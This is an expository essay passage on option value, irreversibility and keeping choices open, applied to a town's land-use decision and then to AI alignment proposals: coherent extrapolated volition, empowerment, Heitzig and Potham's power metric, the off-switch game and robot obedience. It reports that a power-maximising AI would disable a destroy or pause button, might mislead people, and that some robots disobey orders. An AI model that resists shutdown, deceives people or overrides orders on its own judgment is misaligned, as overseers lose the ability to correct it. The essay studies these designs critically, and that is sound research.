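One of his examples is a firm that must buy machines before it knows the price of its product, but can hire workers afterwards. If the firm will learn the price in time to adjust its workforce, it buys fewer machines when workers can easily take their place. When workers can't, the firm may buy more machines, even though the purchase is irreversible, because it will need them to take advantage of a high price.

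Later economists derived conditions that seemed to confine the Arrow–Fisher result to a narrow set of cases. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that these conditions guarantee the result but aren't necessary for it. They slightly alter one benefit function in a numerical example where the result fails, and show that it then holds even though the condition still isn't met. They think the true exceptions are special cases that probably matter little in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* also finds that the result holds widely, but that it fails when people are very unwilling to accept less at one time in return for more at another. An AI advising on a single plot can rely on the simple version of the result. An AI deciding how much of a district to build on should work out the effect of learning for that case instead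 of assuming that learning favours building less.

### Wanting a longer menu

Arrow and Fisher derive a reason to stay flexible from a forecast, but another line of work starts from the wish to stay flexible. The economist Tjalling Koopmans discussed this wish in a 1962 discussion paper, *On Flexibility of Future Preference*. He later described a planner who gives up some satisfaction now "to leave open more doors in the future", for example by building equipment that suits many kinds of production even though specialised equipment would be cheaper. Koopmans thought the idea was important for long-range planning but hard to formalise, and said his own attempts "did not carry very far".

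Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered how people rank menus from which they will choose later. Someone who knows her own tastes should judge a menu by its best dish, so if she prefers fish to steak, a restaurant that serves both is no better than one that serves only fish. Yet many people would book the one that serves both. Kreps allowed for this with two conditions. The first is that a longer menu is never worse than a shorter one contained in it. The second is that if adding a dish to a menu brings no benefit, adding it to a longer version of that menu brings none either.

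He proved that anyone whose rankings meet these conditions behaves as if she gave each menu the value

Σ (over possible future tastes *s*) of the utility, under taste *s*, of the best item on the menu

She behaves as if she were unsure what she will want. The town's calculation has the same form. Its menu contains "housing" and "open land", and each value of *D* has a probability.

The theorem doesn't show that she is unsure, since she may just enjoy having a choice. An observer also can't recover her forecast from her bookings, because many different lists of possible tastes fit the same rankings. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) removed much of this ambiguity by considering a richer set of choices. It also allowed for people who sometimes prefer a shorter menu, as Alice did when she told her assistant to refuse any future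 request for fast food. An AI that notices a user paying extra for refundable tickets can reasonably infer that she values flexibility, but it should ask her what she is unsure about.

### What the town's option is worth

Return to the site where use begins in year *t*, so that nobody loses anything by putting off the decision until then. If the town commits to housing today, the expected gain over open land is 3. If it chooses in year *t*, once it knows *D*, it gets *D* when *D* is positive and 0 otherwise. For a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected value of the larger of *D* and 0 is

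μ × Φ(μ/σ) + σ × φ(μ/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point and Φ is the share of the curve to the left of that point. In year 10, σ is 6.3 and μ/σ is 0.47, so the formula gives 3 × 0.68 + 6.3 × 0.36, or about 4.30.

| Use begins in | Commit to housing today | Choose when the year comes | Option value | Chance of choosing open land | Average loss avoided in those cases |
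|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 3.00 | 3.06 | 0.06 | 7% | 0.9 |
| Year 10 | 3.00 | 4.30 | 1.30 | 32% | 4.1 |
| Year 30 | 3.00 | 6.03 | 3.03 | 39% | 7.7 |

The option value is the chance that the town will change its mind multiplied by the average loss it avoids when it does. Both grow as the forecast widens. Between years 10 and 30 the chance rises only from 32% to 39%, so most of the increase in option value comes from the larger losses avoided. The larger possible gains and losses cancel out if the town commits today, but a town that can choose later keeps the gains and avoids the losses.

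This example follows a general rule, which *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) proves for companies deciding when to install an AI system while the technology improves. Widening the forecast of future progress without moving its average raises the value of waiting, but only if the wider forecast includes outcomes that would change the decision. The value of installing the system now stays the same, as long as it rises in a straight line with progress. If *D* could range from 1 to 5, or from 0.5 to 5.5, the town would build in every case and the option would be worth nothing.

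A building's design can also keep a choice open. Suppose the town could build homes that can later be taken down and moved at no further cost, and that this design costs £1 million more than ordinary flats. At a horizon of one year, the option is worth only £60,000, so the design would not be worth the extra money. Without discounting, it would be worth it at any horizon longer than about seven and a half years.

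Ordinary flats aren't completely irreversible either, since the town can demolish them. Fisher and Krutilla credit Weisbrod with the point that expensive restoration is also a reason to hesitate. If clearing the flats in year 30 would cost £10 million, the town would do it only if residents then preferred open land by more than that. Being able to clear them raises the value of committing today from 3.00 to 3.63, so the value of waiting falls by about a fifth, from 3.03 to 2.40.

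### Knowledge has to arrive in time

The table assumes that the town will know *D* exactly when it chooses. The option value comes from the uncertainty that clears up before the decision, and the total width of the forecast can be a poor guide to how much will. Suppose the homes would open in year 30, but the town has to decide earlier because builders need notice.

| Date of the decision | Spread resolved by then | Spread still left | Option value |
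|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0 | 11.0 | 0 |
| Year 10 | 6.3 | 8.9 | 1.30 |
| Year 25 | 10.0 | 4.5 | 2.67 |
| Year 30 | 11.0 | 0 | 3.03 |

Deciding five years early loses little value, because by year 25 the town has learned most of what it will ever know. But if residents' answers are so noisy that a survey in year 30 resolves only half the variance, the option is worth 1.82 instead of 3.03. An AI that reports a wide forecast should also say when it expects the forecast to narrow and what would narrow it, because waiting improves the decision only if the forecast narrows.

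If residents can form a preference only by living with the change, the town could build six homes in one corner and see how people feel about them after a few years. Tewari models such pilots separately from waiting. In his model, a pilot builds the company's ability to use the technology, and it beats waiting exactly when the expected value of that ability exceeds the pilot's cost. For the town, the benefit would be better knowledge of *D*. However, the six homes would also change what residents are used to, so the pilot would partly create the preference it was meant to reveal.

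The spread that matters is also that of *D*, the difference in value between housing and open land. If a growing population made both more valuable by the same amount, forecasts of each would widen but *D* would not change, and the option would gain nothing. *Species Preservation and Biodiversity Value* makes a similar point about conserving several species that can substitute for one another. In its model, more volatile values make it worth more to keep a variety of species, but less so if those values rise and fall together. Suppose two possible uses of a site have the same average value, each with a spread of £10 million. Being able to pick the better one later is worth £5.6 million if their values move independently, but half that if the correlation between them is 0.75. A town that wants to leave its successors a real choice should therefore keep alternatives that would be wanted in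 different circumstances. For example, one meadow and one disused factory may offer more choice than three similar meadows.

### How far ahead an option is worth most

So far the figures give a pound in year 30 the same weight as a pound today. If the town discounts later benefits, for whatever reason, the option value has a peak. Suppose the mean of *D* is 0, so that housing and open land look equally good now. The formula then reduces to σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. With a random walk, σ is 2√*t*, and the value today of an option to choose in year *t* is

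0.8 × √*t* × e^(−*rt*)

where *r* is the discount rate. The spread adds to this value at a proportional rate of 1/(2*t*) a year, while discounting takes away *r* a year. The two are equal when *t* = 1/(2*r*), which is 25 years at a rate of 2% and 50 years at 1%. Beyond that date the forecast goes on widening, but it does so more slowly than the discounting shrinks the result.

With mean reversion, the peak comes much sooner because the spread soon stops growing. If a tenth of any deviation disappears each year and the long-run average is also 0, the peak comes in about year 9 at a 2% discount rate.

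| Year of the choice | Option value today, random walk | Option value today, mean reversion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.07 | 1.40 |
| 25 | 2.42 | 1.11 |
| 50 | 2.08 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1.08 | 0.25 |

For the town's actual forecast, which starts at 3, whether the preference for housing follows a random walk or mean reversion can decide whether the movable homes are worth building. Mean reversion again assumes that the preference tends to fall back towards 1. The town pays the extra £1 million today, so it should compare that with the discounted option value. With a random walk, the option is worth £1.07 million today for a ten-year horizon and £1.66 million for thirty years, so the homes are worth building. With mean reversion, it is worth £0.82 million and £0.73 million, so they aren't. An AI that thought the two models equally likely would recommend the movable homes for year 30 (average £1.20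 million) but not for year 10 (£0.94 million). If it could not assign probabilities to the models, it would need another method.

Assuming fixed dates also understates the value of flexibility, because many towns could build in any year. Maler and Fisher treat this as a "stopping problem", like deciding when, if ever, to cut an old forest that is also valuable standing. Suppose *D* follows a random walk with a yearly standard deviation of *s*, and the town receives whatever *D* is on the day the homes open. The standard solution is to build once *D* reaches *s*/√(2*r*), where *r* is the discount rate. If *s* is £2 million and *r* is 2%, the threshold is £10 million, so the town should wait even though housing is already ahead by £3 million. Holding the option is worth about £5 million today, compared with £3 million for building at once. If preferences moved twice as much each year, the threshold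 would double to £20 million.

An uncomfortable consequence of this rule is that the site may well stay a meadow for a generation in which residents mostly prefer housing, since there is a 48% chance that *D* will not reach 10 in the first 30 years. The calculation accounts for this loss only through the discount rate.

### What waiting costs

People usually lose something while they wait. If the homes could open now, the families who would have lived in them go without for each year of delay. In the original forecast, waiting until year 10 gains £1.30 million, so without discounting it is worthwhile only if the delay costs less than £130,000 a year. Waiting until year 30 gains £3.03 million, which lowers that limit to about £101,000 a year. The limit falls because the option value grows more slowly as the years pass, while the cost of delay adds up at a steady rate.

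The delay also harms the families who need homes in 2027, while the residents of year 30 get the choice. The calculation adds the harm and the benefit together as if both fell on the same person, so a planner could accept every number and still think the delay unfair to the families.

Options can also expire, for example if the owner sells the site or the only builder willing to use movable homes closes. A constant yearly chance *p* of losing the option has the same effect as adding *p* to the discount rate. With a discount rate of 2% and a 2% yearly chance of losing the option, the value of a choice between equally attractive uses peaks after 12.5 years instead of 25. An option is also worth less if whoever holds it later is unlikely to use it well.

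The calculation also treats *D* as unaffected by the wait, but keeping a site as a meadow for thirty years will shape what its neighbours want.

### When inaction is the irreversible step

Leaving things alone keeps both choices open in the town, but not in every case. Fisher and Hanemann built their model for polluted lakes, where the damage comes from failing to act. Nutrients from sewage feed algae, and the algae recycle them after the inflow stops, so the lake doesn't recover along the path by which it declined. If another species has taken the trout's place, the trout may never come back. Here the prospect of learning strengthens the case for building a sewage treatment plant now.

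But the treatment works also costs money that nobody can recover. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, notes that most investment spending is largely irreversible and that firms can often delay it to wait for better information. Climate policy has both problems on a very large scale. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, which is a reason to cut emissions before knowing exactly how much later people will mind the damage. But there is also a reason to wait before building wind farms and clean steelworks, because the money spent on them is hard to recover.

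Suppose a country can replace an old plant with a clean one for £10 billion, either now or in ten years. The old plant's emissions damage a coral reef, and there is an even chance that in ten years people will care deeply about the reef or not at all. If they care, they will want the clean plant and will also bear a loss of £*x* billion from the ten years of emissions. If they don't, they will have no use for the clean plant. Leaving discounting aside, building now costs £10 billion. Waiting costs £(10 + *x*) billion if people come to care and nothing if they don't, which averages £(5 + *x*/2) billion. The country should therefore wait if *x* is less than 10 and build now if it is more. A rule of keeping options open doesn't settle the choice, because building now gives up the chance to save the money and waiting gives up the chance to prevent the ten years of emissions.

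The economist Charles Kolstad modelled both kinds of irreversibility in 1996. He found that the persistence of emissions affects today's policy only if later people might want to push emissions below zero, since otherwise they can make up for earlier emissions by emitting less. The sunk cost of clean investment has a more immediate effect, and in his model it favoured investing less until more was known. In 1997 Alistair Ulph and David Ulph showed that the results of Arrow, Fisher and Henry don't automatically apply to global warming. They proved that the prospect of learning does justify lower emissions now if a planner who expected to learn nothing would already want to take gas back out of the air.

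Both papers dealt with uncertainty about the damage from warming. Uncertainty about how much people will mind that damage enters the calculation in the same way, but the answer depends on the size of each irreversible loss, and some of those losses can be changed. If the country could sell the clean plant for £6 billion if nobody wanted it, building now would cost £7 billion on average instead of £10 billion, and would be the better choice whenever *x* was more than 4. Equipment with other uses, the kind Koopmans had in mind, can therefore be a reason to act sooner.

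## Can an AI keep choices open for people without knowing their goals?

Every option value in the town example came from a forecast of *D*. An AI whose forecast is too vague to calculate these values might still try to keep people's choices open, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, recommended in 2004. Researchers have since looked for ways to measure how much choice a person has without predicting what she will choose.

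### Spread, muddle and distance

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what an AI far more capable than people should aim for. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Fred chooses box A, but his *volition*, meaning what he would want if he knew better, is box B. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI work out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, came closer to their own ideals and had matured further together. The AI would act where people's volitions agreed.

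This is harder than predicting what residents will want in 2040, because it concerns people wiser than anyone may ever become. Yudkowsky named three things that weaken such a forecast. *Spread* is unpredictability, much as in the town, such as a 30% chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred would not want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to Fred as he is now. He would readily agree with it after an explanation if the distance were short, but would find it incomprehensible if the distance were long.

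Yudkowsky wrote that the AI should "leave options open, waiting for our decision" where spread makes humanity's course unpredictable. He also wanted spread, muddle and distance to count more heavily against reasons to act than against reasons to refrain. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow. He thought this might be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If spread and muddle grow too large, the AI should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in an orderly way instead of guessing.

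This caution makes sense for cheesecake, since people can bake more later, but not for the polluted lake, where doing nothing kills the trout. Yudkowsky gave no formula for how fast either kind of reason should weaken.

### What became of the proposal

Yudkowsky changed his mind about some of these rules within two days and said so in the same essay. He worried that if the AI needed so much agreement before acting, people would find it hard to improve on the programmers' first design. He still thought the rules might be part of a pleasant future society, but no longer thought the AI's starting instructions had to include them. The same worry applies to any rule that protects existing arrangements, since it also protects the mistakes of the people who set them up.

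Alignment Forum's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that if extrapolating people's wishes could lead to several outcomes, the AI should keep acceptable routes open instead of choosing between them. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, which sets out his later view, keeps this idea. For example, if nearly everyone wants not to be turned into paperclips but people never agree on pizza toppings, the AI should prevent them from being turned into paperclips and leave the toppings alone. The article also describes the scheme as far too difficult for a first attempt at such an AI, which should carry out limited tasks instead.

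People's volitions may agree on very little. Someone's mood when she first hears an argument can affect which arguments she trusts afterwards, so extrapolating even one person's volition might give many different results. Arbital replies that designers should suspect their method if it finds no agreement even about survival. *coherent extrapolated dreaming* questions an earlier step, asking what kind of model would capture the part of a person that extrapolation is supposed to amplify. It uses a Twitter imitator as a thought experiment.

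Someone also has to decide whose volitions to include. Arbital gives equal weight to everyone now alive and lets them decide whether to include the dead. A commenter on the page replies that one could argue just as well for weighting people by their present influence, or for including later generations.

In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts a more damaging objection from Thomas Cederborg to a scheme in which people's extrapolated selves bargain, and a randomly chosen one rules if the bargaining fails. Suppose 1% of them want to torment everyone else, and this would be 100 times as bad as a good outcome is good. For the others, the expected value of a random ruler is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing. The 1% could therefore demand nearly everything in return for not tormenting anyone.

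### Measuring control instead of wants

Another approach does without any prediction of wants. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined *empowerment* as the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about what happens next. For any way of choosing actions, that amount is

uncertainty about the outcome − uncertainty that remains once the action is known

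Suppose a woman can walk through either of two doors, which lead to different rooms. An onlooker who thinks both doors equally likely has 1 bit of uncertainty about where she will end up, and learning which door she picks removes all of it, so her empowerment is 1 bit. With four doors to four different rooms, it would be 2 bits. Her empowerment would be zero if both doors led to the same room, or if the room were chosen at random whichever door she took.

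Work on preventing side effects has produced related ideas. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed penalising an AI for making states of the world harder to reach than they would otherwise have been, and Krakovna later worked on penalties for closing off future tasks. In 2020 Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a penalty for changing how well the AI could achieve a range of other goals. Such penalties would give an AI sent to fetch a cup a reason not to break a vase on the way, even if nobody had mentioned the vase. But they do not measure what people can bring about by their own actions. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) points out that a person may lose control over an outcome even though it remains reachable, because somebody else can still produce it.

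*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies empowerment to an assistant that helps people write code. The assistant learns from the longest continuations of a person's code whose combined probability, as estimated by a language model, stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the next four pieces of code have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5. The combined probability is 0.77 after three pieces and 0.38 after four, so the assistant should write three and stop. The programmer skips the routine part and makes the design decision herself. The assistant doesn't need to work out what she is trying to build, because it writes only what it can predict with confidence. However, it predicts only seconds ahead, and she can delete whatever it writes.

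### Heitzig and Potham's measure of power

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham designed an AI that aims to increase people's ability to reach whatever goals they turn out to have. They revised the design in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). The AI does not guess what anyone wants. It needs a model of how the world works, a list of goals people might have, and a prediction of what each person would do if they had a given goal. The 2026 version then takes five steps.

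1. For each person and each goal, the AI estimates her *capability*, which is the probability that she would attain the goal if she had it, with a reduction for delay.
2. It combines these into her individual power, log₂ Σ (capability)^ζ. Heitzig and Potham recommend ζ = 2. Someone who can choose between two goals and be sure of attaining either has log₂(1 + 1), or 1 bit. Someone with four goals and a 50% chance of attaining whichever she picks has log₂(4 × 0.25), or 0 bits, because squaring favours reliability.
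3. It combines everyone's power *I* into *P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*), where ξ sets how much the AI dislikes inequality. At ξ = 1, a person with *k* reliable options contributes 1/*k* to the sum, and the AI wants the sum to be small.
4. It combines power across time and possible futures into *L* = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵘ × 2^(−η*P*ᵤ))^ρ]. Here *P*ᵤ is combined power *u* steps from now, γ discounts later steps, and E is an average over possible futures. Larger values of η and ρ make the AI more averse to uneven power over time and to uncertainty.
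5. It favours actions that lead to more long-term power, but only softly. If one action scores a bit higher than another, the AI picks it 2^β times as often, which is 32 times as often when β is 5.

Step 4 favours a steady range of choice. For one person, with ξ, η and ρ set to 1 and no discounting, three options in each of two years give a sum of 0.67, while one option followed by nine gives 1.11, which is worse. Step 5 is soft as a precaution, because Heitzig and Potham expect their formula to miss some aspects of power, and an AI that pursued it without restraint might damage whatever it leaves out.

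The 2025 paper reaches similar formulas by combining a list of requirements with some convenient choices. The 2026 paper derives most of them from stated axioms and adds an explicit allowance for uncertainty. The 2025 paper also assumes that people prepare for the worst action the AI hasn't ruled out, which gives the AI a reason to make commitments. The 2026 paper can use other models of behaviour, including ones in which people adapt to what the AI has done before.

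### What such an AI would do

The only experiment, in the 2025 paper, used a small grid in which a locked door separates a simulated person from her goal. The AI did not know the goal and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that an AI can be useful without guessing a goal, at least where one obstacle blocks many goals, though few obstacles in a town are like that.

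The other results are calculations for simplified cases. An AI that maximised Klyubin's empowerment would offer as many options as possible, but one that maximised Heitzig and Potham's measure would stop adding options when a longer menu caused too many mistakes. If a person picks options by the exponential rule described earlier, with reliability β and a value of 1 for the option she wants and 0 for the rest, their measure is highest with about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options. At β = 2 and ζ = 2, this is six. Yet she gets what she wants only 60% of the time with six options, compared with 88% with two, so many people would choose the shorter menu.

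The AI would also ask for confirmation before acting on an order, because the order might be a slip. Suppose the person errs 10% of the time and each step of delay reduces her capability by 1%. Her capability is 0.89 without confirmation and 0.96 with one request. A second request lowers it slightly because it adds delay and another chance to slip. Heitzig and Potham therefore have the AI ask once, whereas their 2025 paper gives two requests for the same error rate. The AI eventually obeys, since otherwise the person would not have the choice at all.

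The results for off switches are less reassuring. In one simulation, a person has 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without it. The AI disables a "destroy" button if there is an appreciable chance that she would use it, because its destruction would end that help permanently. It leaves a pause button working only if it expects her to press it less than about one time in eleven. An AI that overrated its own usefulness would disable the pause button too readily. Heitzig and Potham also acknowledge that the AI might mislead people about each other's behaviour if this helped those people reach their goals.

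### Protecting options more when the forecast is vague

The AI treats every goal on its list alike, regardless of how likely people are to want each one. Under the rule in *Constructive Alignment*, the AI's protection of options would depend on the forecast. The AI should protect options more as it becomes less confident about a person's preferences, or when its estimate of them is internally inconsistent or looks unstable over the relevant period. The paper presents this rule as one of five limits on how an AI may pursue people's well-being, but gives formulas only for the other four.

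Heitzig and Potham suggest weighting each goal by the current probability that the person has it, a change that could supply a formula. The table applies this weighting to the town's site, treating the town as a single person and ignoring discounting. It shows how much power the town loses by committing to housing today instead of waiting to choose until use begins.

| Use begins in | Power lost, goals weighted equally | Power lost, goals weighted by probability | Option value |
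|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1 bit | 0.10 bits | £0.06 million |
| Year 10 | 1 bit | 0.55 bits | £1.30 million |
| Year 30 | 1 bit | 0.72 bits | £3.03 million |

If all goals get equal weight, keeping the choice open matters as much in year 1 as in year 30. Weighting goals by their probability makes protection grow as the forecast widens, as *Constructive Alignment* recommends. But between years 10 and 30 the lost power rises by only about a third, while the option value more than doubles. The measure records whether the town gets what it wants but leaves out how much it minds when it doesn't. The probabilities also have to come from a preference forecast, so an AI that can't estimate them has to weight all goals equally.

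*Constructive Alignment* adds that an AI should consider more than the options available in the outside world. A recommender could leave every book in the library available and still narrow what a reader can imagine wanting. The AI therefore also has to predict how it will influence her beliefs and preferences, which is at least as hard as forecasting what she will want.

### Deciding which options count

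Suppose the town could build flats in any of 16 colours or keep the meadow. If each result is a separate goal, the town has 17 options, or 4.09 bits. If it commits to flats but leaves the colour open, it has 16 options, or 4 bits. Losing the meadow therefore reduces the measure by only 0.09 bits, although the meadow is the only option that most residents would miss. If the list contained just "flats" and "meadow", the loss would be 1 bit.

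Heitzig and Potham warn that some goals come in many more variations than others, and that a badly chosen list of goals could distort the results or let someone manipulate them. One remedy in their 2026 paper is to count every possible state of the world as a goal, so that nobody has to draw up a list. But the count then depends on how finely the AI's model divides the world. They had rejected a similar idea in 2025, partly for this reason.

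They also hope to draw the list from what language models have learned about human goals in general, which would avoid collecting data on particular people. This seems more promising, because a language model could rank the meadow as more important than the colour of the flats. But its ranking would be based on the goals of people who have already written about them, and the residents of 2120 may care about distinctions that nobody draws today. The approach requires less foresight than a preference forecast, but it still requires some idea of which differences people will care about.

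### When one person's options cost another hers

An assistant that books the best meeting rooms for a manager gives her more freedom and her colleagues less. Yang and colleagues tested such conflicts in small simulated grids containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that can move boxes. They trained the assistant to maximise the user's empowerment. In 27% to 96% of the grids, depending on the conditions, the bystander had less empowerment than under a reference assistant, such as one acting at random. Yang and colleagues designed the grids to bring out these conflicts, so the percentages don't show how often such conflicts would occur in an office. More capable assistants did not always do more harm, and changing the assistant's objective made a large difference even in the same layout.

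Heitzig and Potham respond by counting everyone and giving extra protection to people with little power. At ξ = 1, taking away a person's last choice by reducing her options from two to one adds 1/2 to the sum the AI tries to keep small. No gain to one neighbour who already has two options can make up for this, but gains to two such neighbours can. If each goes from two options to five, the total for all three people falls from 1.5 to 1.4. They prove that the protection holds against gains to *k* such neighbours when *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting a person's last choice against gains to everyone else in a town of 1,000 would therefore require a ξ of about 10. Heitzig and Potham admit that such strong aversion to inequality may look extreme, but defend it as a kind of minimal individual right.

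Adding up individual power also works badly for decisions that people make together. Suppose 2,500 residents will vote on the site. Heitzig and Potham have the AI average over everything the other residents might want, so whichever result one resident wants, she gets it about half the time. Her power over the site is log₂(0.25 + 0.25), or −1 bit. If the town commits to housing today, one result is certain and the other impossible, which gives log₂(1 + 0), or 0 bits. The AI would score every resident as more powerful after the town had given up its choice. Heitzig and Potham mention that one could also measure the power of groups, which would be essential for a town.

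Another difficulty is that combined power depends on the number of people. Since each person adds something to the sum, doubling the population lowers combined power by one bit even if everyone has as many options as before. This would count against the flats merely because people would live in them. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of this kind when an AI makes decisions on a very large scale, but they don't resolve them.

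### Wanting fewer options

Alice's rule against unhealthy food prevents her from reaching one possible goal, eating fast food tonight, but makes it easier to reach another, going a month without any. Heitzig and Potham's AI could support her rule or override it, depending on how many goals of each kind are on its list. It would also consider whether the food might harm her enough to reduce her power later. It would not give her request any special authority, because it doesn't try to learn which goals she actually has. Weighting goals by how likely she is to have them would help, since her request is good evidence of what she wants.

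The measure also leaves out how good the options are. By this measure, a tenant with one flat she loves has less power than a tenant who can choose among five damp ones. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the AI could serve its user in the ordinary way, as long as it does not reduce people's combined power in the long run. The AI could then find the first tenant another flat she would love, instead of giving her a longer list of flats.

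### When caution leaves too little to do

An AI that acts only where everyone's volitions agree may rarely act. *Constructive Alignment*, which makes a similar criticism of ParetoUD, would limit how an AI may influence people instead of ruling influence out, with stricter requirements for more influential systems. But the paper leaves open how strict each limit should be, and an AI with very tight limits would be just as passive.

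As the locked door showed, Heitzig and Potham's AI has a reason to act, but the same reason leads it to protect itself from being switched off. They reply that it would do this only when doing so increases people's combined power, so the behaviour may not be undesirable. That reply is weak because it assumes that the formula measures power correctly, while the case for soft maximisation assumes that it doesn't. Their other suggestions are more practical. Designers could have the AI plan as if it might break down or turn against people, which would discourage it from making people dependent on it. They also call for independent researchers to look for failures.

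Using combined power as a limit instead of a goal would give the AI less reason to resist being switched off, but it might also leave the AI with no permitted action. The country with the damaged reef could face this problem, since building the clean plant and waiting would each close off a choice.

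## When should an AI leave the decision to people, and to which people?

If an AI can't find an action that keeps every choice open, it can still defer to people. Deferring improves the decision only if those people know something the AI doesn't, though they may have a right to decide regardless of what they know. Most of the formal work is about one person who knows exactly what she wants. In the town's case, however, the people who will know what they want in year 30 aren't available to ask.

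### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled a robot that is considering an action and a person who can switch it off. The action is worth *U* to her. She knows *U*, but the robot has only a probability distribution for it. The robot can do one of three things:

1. It can act at once, bypassing her, which is worth *U*.
2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
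3. It can propose the action and wait. This is worth *U* if she lets it go ahead and 0 if she switches it off.

A robot that decides alone picks whichever of the first two is better on average, so it expects the larger of E[*U*] and 0, where E stands for the average over its forecast. If it waits, a person who makes no mistakes allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. The gain from waiting is therefore

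E[larger of *U* and 0] − larger of E[*U*] and 0

This can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. It is the option-value formula with a person making the choice. If *U* is the town's *D* and the AI defers to someone who knows *D*, it gains £0.06 million by deferring in year 1, £1.30 million in year 10 and £3.03 million in year 30.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) repeats an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant thinks an expensive hotel could be worth anywhere from −40 to 60 for its user, with every value equally likely. Booking it without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, the user agrees 60% of the time, and in those cases the hotel is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18 on average.

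The argument depends on the robot treating the person's use of the off switch as evidence about *U*. The robot has a reason to leave the switch working because the person presses it when *U* is negative. If the robot regarded being switched off as a random event, waiting would only reduce the chance of doing something it already thought worthwhile.

An overconfident AI is hard to correct, so designers might try to make it more deferential by making its forecasts vaguer than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the AI less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from, because it can't work out what to propose.

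### How much human error the town can tolerate

Suppose the people who decide for the town pick the wrong option with probability *e*, regardless of how much is at stake. The calculation for a site that comes into use in year 10 has four steps.

1. If they always choose correctly, deferring is worth 4.30 (in millions of pounds, as before).
2. If they always choose wrongly, they build exactly when residents prefer open land. This is worth −1.30.
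3. With an error rate of *e*, deferring is worth (1 − *e*) × 4.30 − *e* × 1.30, or 4.30 − 5.60*e*.
4. Committing to housing is worth 3, so deferring is better as long as *e* is below 1.30/5.60, or 23%.

The 1.30 is the option value, and the 5.60 is the average size of *D*, ignoring its sign. The same division gives the limit for any forecast that favours building on average.

| Use begins in | Option value | Average size of *D* | Highest error rate at which deferring wins | Gain from deferring if people err 10% of the time |
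|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.06 | 3.12 | 2% | −0.25 |
| Year 10 | 1.30 | 5.60 | 23% | 0.74 |
| Year 30 | 3.03 | 9.07 | 33% | 2.13 |

The AI is so sure of its forecast for year 1 that even fairly careful people would do worse, but for year 30 it should accept the judgment of people who are wrong nearly a third of the time.

People's mistakes may also be less costly than this assumes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider someone who errs mostly when little is at stake. Under the exponential rule described earlier, people who pick the better of two options £2 million apart 73% of the time would choose wrongly in 14% of cases in year 10. Deferring to them gains £1.00 million, because most of their mistakes happen when *D* is close to zero. It would gain £0.50 million if mistakes were as common in big decisions as in small ones. People might instead err more in large, unusual decisions,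 since they get little practice at them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs and any pattern of error, and shows that the robot's choice then depends on only five statistics.

Asking has drawbacks, which *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds to the model. With a 10% error rate, a consultation about year 10 is worth holding only if it costs the town less than £740,000. A personal agent that orders groceries gains much less from asking, and its user may stop reading its questions if it asks too many.

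### Should an AI ever disobey?

A self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery should not offer the child an off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to show that an AI should sometimes overrule people. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies the question in a model where a person gives a robot a series of orders. The robot infers her preferences from the orders and can disobey them. The paper proves that the best such robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and that it obeys every order only if she makes no mistakes. As it learns her preferences, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are right.

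Something similar would happen in the town. Suppose that by year 25 the AI's forecast for year 30 still has a mean of 3, but its standard deviation has fallen from 11 to 4.5. The highest human error rate at which deferring is the better choice then falls from 33% to about 15%. An AI that defers only because it is uncertain will defer less as the date approaches, even if people are no less reliable than before.

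Disobedience is good if the AI's model of people is correct. Milli and colleagues simulated what happens when the model is wrong, with a person whose preferences depended on ten features of each action. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models left features out obeyed too little, and some did worse than if they had followed orders. A planning AI with data on rents and traffic, but none on what the meadow means to people who walk there, would also obey too little. It would treat the council's refusal to build as an error, when the council had noticed something the AI's model left out.

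Milli and colleagues suggest a way to detect such gaps. The robot starts by obeying several orders, ten in their simulations. For each order, it works out which preferences would make that order most likely, ignoring the other orders, and checks whether it would have chosen the same action based on those preferences. A robot with a complete model should nearly always agree with the order. If it often disagrees, its model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this check improved the results of robots whose models lacked features and did not worsen the results of the others.

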